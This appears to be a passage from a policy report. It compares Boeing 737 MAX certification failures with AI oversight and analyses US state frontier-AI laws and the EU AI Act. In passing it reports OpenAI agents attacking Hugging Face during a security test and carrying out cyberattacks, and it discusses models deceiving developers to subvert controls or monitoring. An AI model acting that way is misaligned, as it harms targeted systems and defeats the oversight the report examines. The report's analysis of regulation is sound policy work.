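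Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX. If the FAA required it, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing risked losing that money if it added a new system that pilots had to learn about.

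The House committee reconstructed what each side knew.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds; investigators found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact"; an authorised representative agrees | Investigators found no evidence that the representative reported this |
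| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed | Hours later, officials agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual; they learn of the redesign only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discount | The representative does not pass on the concerns |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most of the fleet | Officials learn of this only after the first crash, more than a year later |

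It remains unclear whether Boeing coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. Several of the omissions broke no rule, because representatives did not have to report everything they knew. Some also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

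Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the inspector general largely agreed. According to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), he found that both had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Stricter compliance with the same process might therefore not have revealed the danger.

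Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But investigators for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. They also said senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

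### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. It had developed the same fault the previous day, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the controls MCAS was moving.

The FAA and Boeing sent pilots advisories that did not mention MCAS by name; the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding them. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the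 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

Delegation better explains why the FAA certified the MAX than why it waited to ground the plane after the Lion Air crash. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification, but the people who understood MCAS worked for Boeing. After the crash, the FAA had its own alarming forecast and still didn't act on it by grounding the plane. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety. More engineers would have helped the FAA understand MCAS, but its leaders could still have ignored them.

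The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars, which shows that the FAA had real power to stop the plane from flying. Foreign regulators' independent decisions to ground it made it harder for the FAA to keep waiting to do the same.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with several rules that each address something that went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The FAA also has to approve the people who represent it inside the company, and it can fine managers who interfere with them.

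The DOT Office of Inspector General had begun a series of reviews at the request of the transportation secretary and members of Congress. It found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's representatives and struggled with limited engineering resources (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress (Shepardson, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*, 2021).

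Congress waived part of the new law under commercial pressure. The 737 lacks a modern system that helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. The FAA had exempted the MAX from having to include one, partly because of the expense. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without such a system after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and its chief executive suggested the company might cancel the MAX 10. Congress exempted both versions but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

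The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes it as the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements, with extra protection against false angle-of-attack readings. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to update existing MAX aircraft.

### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without its four bolts. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that ineffective FAA surveillance had contributed. The 2020 law concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this accident came from a manufacturing error in a sound design. Mike Whitaker,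 then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on checking paperwork.

The FAA briefly grounded similar aircraft and limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. The cap was a powerful penalty because customers pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery. But a strike and factory problems kept production below 38 for much of 2024, so the cap did not always reduce Boeing's sales.

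The FAA raised its limit on Boeing's 737 MAX production to 42 a month in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. Catchpole and Shepardson's *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) reports that Boeing was studying further increases by July. But Boeing has struggled to build as many planes as it is already allowed to. Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said on 27 October that proving the company could sustain 47 a month was taking longer than expected. Boeing now plans to reach 52 in the second half of 2027.

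The FAA has also restored Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which every finished aircraft needs. It had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates in alternating weeks. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reports that over eight months the FAA found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. In July 2026 it let Boeing issue them full-time.

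Alternating weeks were a sensible test, much better than taking Boeing's word. But Boeing knew that its record in those weeks would determine whether it got the power back, so the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave once the FAA watches less closely. The test also covered the inspection of finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in the approval of a design.

Boeing's representatives still faced pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected to the door plug. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine is roughly what Boeing would have lost on three of Southwest's aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

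### How the criminal case ended

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. The door plug blew out two days before the agreement was due to expire, as the families' lawyer recounts in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

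Under President Trump, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the new terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing to spend on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, and Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026).

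O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a civil court in August. Boeing has paid heavily for the crashes but has no criminal conviction for misleading its regulator.

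### What AI evaluators depend on

Outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developer even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. They usually test a model through an interface that the developer controls, for as long as the developer allows. They may also need the developer to explain how it trained the model. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about the model, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. If a developer left out something like the ten-second simulator result, the evaluators might never know to ask about it.

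A government agency with the power to block models would also need engineers who could repeat important tests. The law could require developers to report unfavourable results and major changes made after testing began. Developers' safety staff would need a protected way to contact the agency directly. Without this expertise and information, the agency might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

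People at Boeing knew about the weaknesses in MCAS and could have told the FAA. An AI developer may not understand its own model's dangerous behaviour, in which case the agency would lack important information even if the developer were completely honest. Independent testing therefore matters more for AI than for aircraft. An agency can still reasonably use the developer's experts when they know the most about a system, provided that it keeps enough expertise of its own to notice when they are wrong.

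FAA certification has weakened. It failed to catch the flaw in MCAS, and Congress later relaxed part of the reform that followed for Boeing. But the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and limited production after the door-plug failure, and as of early December 2026 Boeing still cannot sell a new airliner without the agency's approval.

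## State laws in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI or given any agency a power like the FAA's to refuse approval, so California, New York and Illinois have written their own laws. These require developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Colorado passed a law covering a much wider group of companies but replaced it before it took effect.

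### One template, three laws

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template.

Much of the wording is identical. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

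The table summarises AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
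| Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for the public and, for internal use of models, for the state | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
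| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

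These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it fails to do so.

SB 53's most important duty is that developers must comply with their own frameworks, which turns voluntary promises into legal obligations. But a developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and nothing in the law forbids such a change. Because the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, company lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

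These laws give no official the power to block a release. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in principle write terms that override part of it. But the president cannot dismiss the state attorneys general who enforce the laws, and all three are elected. Only the state legislatures, Congress or the courts can remove the laws.

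### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to start. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or afterwards.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It does not have to cover incident reporting or the treatment of whistleblowers, which fall under other parts of the Act.

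The Act does not require the auditor to test a model either. An auditor could conclude that a company had followed its framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough. Responsible Care's certificates had a similar weakness, because they were based on chemical companies' procedures rather than their pollution.

The Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it. The developer may require auditors to read the documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Some of these precautions are sensible, since a leaked security report could help someone steal a model. But the Act does not give anyone the job of quickly settling disputes over what is reasonably necessary, and an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare thousands of records.

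The Illinois Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts on frontier-model safety. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois has adopted none of the changes that made audits more honest in Gujarat: random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and unannounced repeat checks. It also sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client.

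Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Illinois officials also receive the redacted version, and if they ask to see the report, the Act allows the developer to redact that copy too. Officials have no routine right to read the unredacted report, but the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit.

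A developer that breaks its own framework has violated the Act, so an auditor's list of deviations, even in a redacted report, could lead the attorney general to evidence that would otherwise be hard to find. But as in Gujarat, honest reports will matter mainly if the state acts on them.

### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. As Mondaq explains, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

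AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone in California who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for violations.

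SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one may help a developer that is sued over harm caused by a model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have a reason to buy an audit, but they may prefer a lenient one if courts cannot easily distinguish it from a rigorous one.

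Nine days later, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. Under the new deadlines, the state must publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether auditors should work permanently inside the laboratories and whether developers should have to build an emergency shutdown, or "kill switch".

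Newsom published the experts' recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout training and deployment, baseline standards set by the state, and power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, this power would apply if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

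The experts also suggested that California consider assigning auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them.

If the legislature accepted these ideas, California would have the strongest audit and shutdown rules of the three states. As of early December 2026, they are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

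### What does a $1 million penalty deter?

A company with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in about $89,400 a minute. A $1 million penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue, and the highest penalty for a single repeat violation in New York or Illinois, $3 million, equals about 34 minutes.

Whether a penalty deters a violation depends on how much the company gains from the violation. The company earns about $900 million in revenue a week. If skipping a required step let it release a model a week earlier, and this raised that week's revenue by just 1%, it would gain $9 million before costs. Even if a $3 million penalty were certain, the company would still be $6 million ahead. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.4 billion for this company.

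From 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the Act's stated penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees, so a company that refused for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, or about four minutes of revenue.

Publicity may deter developers more than the fines do. A business that runs its customer service on a developer's model would want to know if an auditor had found serious security failures. Investors and insurers could also read the audit report. A developer might therefore fix a problem before the audit to keep it out of the report. But publicity can have this effect only if readers can still understand what went wrong after the report is redacted.

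Lawsuits could cost developers much more. None of the three laws lets members of the public sue for violations of the disclosure rules, but all three leave other legal remedies in place. If a model caused a $500 million loss and the developer had ignored the safeguards in its published framework, the victims could use the framework as evidence of negligence. They would still have to prove that this failure caused the loss, which is difficult when several people and programs contributed to it.

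Employees may be the best source of evidence, since outsiders rarely learn that a company decided not to run a test. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the worker shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

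Large developers in California and Illinois must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates. Directors see the reports every quarter, except for allegations against themselves. This makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. California's rules may not cover a contractor who tests models or an engineer who has already quit. The November recommendations would extend the protection to both.

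### Complaints and incident reports

The first public dispute under California's SB 53 concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own framework. Before SB 53, OpenAI's reading of its framework would have been final. Now the state attorney general can ask a court to decide whether the company complied, but no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

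Incident reports are harder to assess because all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. California's emergency office must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027, New York must do so from 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by January 2029. An anonymised count could show that incidents were becoming more common, but customers would not learn which developer had the most.

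Many serious events may never reach these summaries, because a critical safety incident usually has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the company could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. The state could reply that the test was not designed to elicit deception. A law meant to warn officials about dangerous models should not leave such a case in doubt. The November recommendations would expand reporting and shorten California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

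The states' reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, while those in New York and Illinois run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. If OpenAI's incidents of 2026 qualified, the New York and Illinois rule might have required an earlier report, since engineers had seen warning signs about two months before they understood them.

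California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. The case may test whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do, which could matter far more to the industry than a $1 million fine.

### How the bills became weaker

No developer ever had to comply with the most demanding provisions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, to be able to shut a model down completely. The industry fiercely opposed the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Critics feared that it would stifle innovation and open-source AI.

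Newsom vetoed SB 1047. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his objection that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of how people used them. The criticism was fair, since the bill was based mainly on a model's size and cost, but a law of that kind also covers dangerous uses that nobody has discovered yet. The next year he signed SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. His experts recommended adding both after the incidents of 2026.

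New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original bill barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text drops the ban on deployment. It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

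The original $30 million penalty for a second violation would have changed the earlier calculation, because it deters a violation that gains $9 million if the chance of punishment is above 30%. A $3 million penalty would not deter that violation even if punishment were certain.

Illinois, by contrast, added audits to the template with little resistance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records May 2026 votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, and the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored the bill. Bipartisan support makes the law harder to repeal, though legislators may become less united once the audits start to embarrass companies.

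### The federal campaign against state laws

Opponents of state regulation have also tried to remove the states' power to pass such laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The vote left the states free to act, though it was not a clear endorsement of frontier regulation, because some senators were worried about the ban's effect on state child safety and deepfake laws.

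On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. The California Governor's Office responded in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened laws protecting children and older people as well as rules for frontier models. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

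An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by placing an excessive burden on commerce between states. A court case could take years, but the threat of being sued and losing federal money could make other states hesitate to pass similar laws.

The order also told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC proposed a statement on preemption in July 2026, but such a statement only gives the agency's reading of the law, which courts do not have to accept. The preemption argument also fits these three laws poorly, because publishing a safety plan or reporting a cyberattack does not require a model to give a false answer.

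AI companies and investors have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta launched its own group to support candidates for state office. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

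Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. This was a warning to other legislators, but six months later Illinois still passed a stricter law, with no votes against it in the House. The Democrats' victories in November make a federal ban on state laws less likely, but they are poor evidence about the effect of the spending because Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties. The spending may also have deterred legislators from introducing bills, an effect that can't be measured from election results.

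### Do the state laws conflict?

The industry's main argument against state laws is that a developer releases one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Legal teams must track different deadlines and forms, and a single large state can in effect set national policy for people who have no vote there.

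State rules can differ without conflicting. A report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. A developer can publish one framework that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, and neither California nor New York forbids the audit that Illinois requires. DLA Piper (2026) describes the laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency.

The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of much more of its Act if they include equivalent independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom, when he signed the bill, presenting it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". In StateScoop's *Newsom signs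 legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), he calls for national regulation, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois says the states must act because "the federal government is unwilling to step in".

The states have the better argument about these three laws, because a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty complies with all of them. The industry's case would be stronger if states began to set technical standards. California might require a safeguard that made a model fail a test in Illinois, or order the shutdown of a model that hospitals elsewhere relied on. Congress could prevent such conflicts by setting a federal floor or ceiling, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are still negotiating which to choose.

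### Why some developers wanted a law

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. If the law requires every large developer to publish its risk assessments, a careful company is at less of a disadvantage for doing so.

Major developers could also support the law without changing much, because it mostly required them to continue what they were already doing. The legislature noted in SB 53 that they had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. A company that already pays staff to write these frameworks may also welcome a law that imposes the same expense on its rivals.

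Developers may also support a light law to avoid a heavier one. If they oppose every bill, legislators may eventually pass something like SB 1047 after a serious accident. Similar laws in several states could become the basis for a federal law that the companies find tolerable. These motives do not make the laws useless, but a company's support for a rule that changes little is not evidence that it would accept a costly one.

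### Why Colorado gave way

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of AI systems, and the businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The Act was not mainly about frontier models, and a bank or hospital that had never trained a model could have duties under it.

Colorado's AI Act had many local opponents. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In his December order, Trump singled out Colorado, claiming that its ban on discrimination might force models to produce false results. In spring 2026 xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. In May, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law.

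The lawsuits made it riskier to keep the original text, but they were probably not the only cause, because Colorado had been trying to rewrite the Act for more than a year. The effort needed to rewrite the rule (*R* in the earlier arithmetic) was already low because the governor and many local businesses wanted changes. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are harder for opponents to change because they affect only a handful of very large companies, some of which support them.

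But these laws have been easier to defend because they require less of developers. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe, and no official can stop its release. If California adopts a shutdown power, developers will have much more to gain from fighting the law, and support from companies such as Anthropic may not last.

As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is *untested* as a constraint on developers. It has survived the federal campaign against state laws, but no company is publicly known to have given up anything valuable to comply with it. New York's RAISE Act was *weakened* before it took effect, and the Illinois audits are *untested*. Colorado's original Act *failed* because the legislature replaced it before anyone had to obey it.

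## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) has stronger powers over frontier developers than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model, order it off the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which applies in stages. Companies lobbied against parts of it before it passed, and the US government has since joined them.

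### Duties for developers

The Act's rules for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

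Developers have extra duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it to find dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

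### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting the Act's duties. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it tests whether the risk is within that limit and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

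The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if it shows that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

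The AI Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, but the requirement to use outside experts comes from the Code of Practice. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, simplified slightly when she said in November that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer that has not signed the Code must show what *Article 55* calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", and could try to persuade the Commission that its own testers are enough.

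Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

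### How this differs from an annual audit

The EU has two kinds of outside evaluation, but neither follows a yearly timetable like the Illinois audit.

| | Outside evaluation under the Code | Evaluation by the Commission | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | A new model, or a significant change in its risks | Insufficient information, or concern about systemic risk | A year has passed |
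| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission | The developer |
| What the evaluator examines | The model | The model | The developer's compliance with its framework and parts of the law |
| Is it compulsory? | For signatories, with two exceptions | The Commission decides whether to do one; the developer must then give access | Yes |

Neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to pay an outsider to assess each year whether they have kept their promises. A developer that released nothing new for 18 months might go that long without an outside evaluation, even if its security had got worse. An Illinois auditor would at least visit in that time, but would not have to test the model. The European approach is better than the Illinois audit at finding dangerous abilities but worse at finding broken promises.

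### From questions to fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office may evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Developers cannot lawfully refuse the Office, although they can turn down American government testers. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority of its members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

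Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can examine a model's weights and the computers that run it, and can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot learn what they are looking for. METR and the British institute have to negotiate for such access.

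The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with AI providers, and any contracts they have had with such providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. In this respect the arrangement is more like the reformed audits in Gujarat than those planned in Illinois.

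Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may then require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

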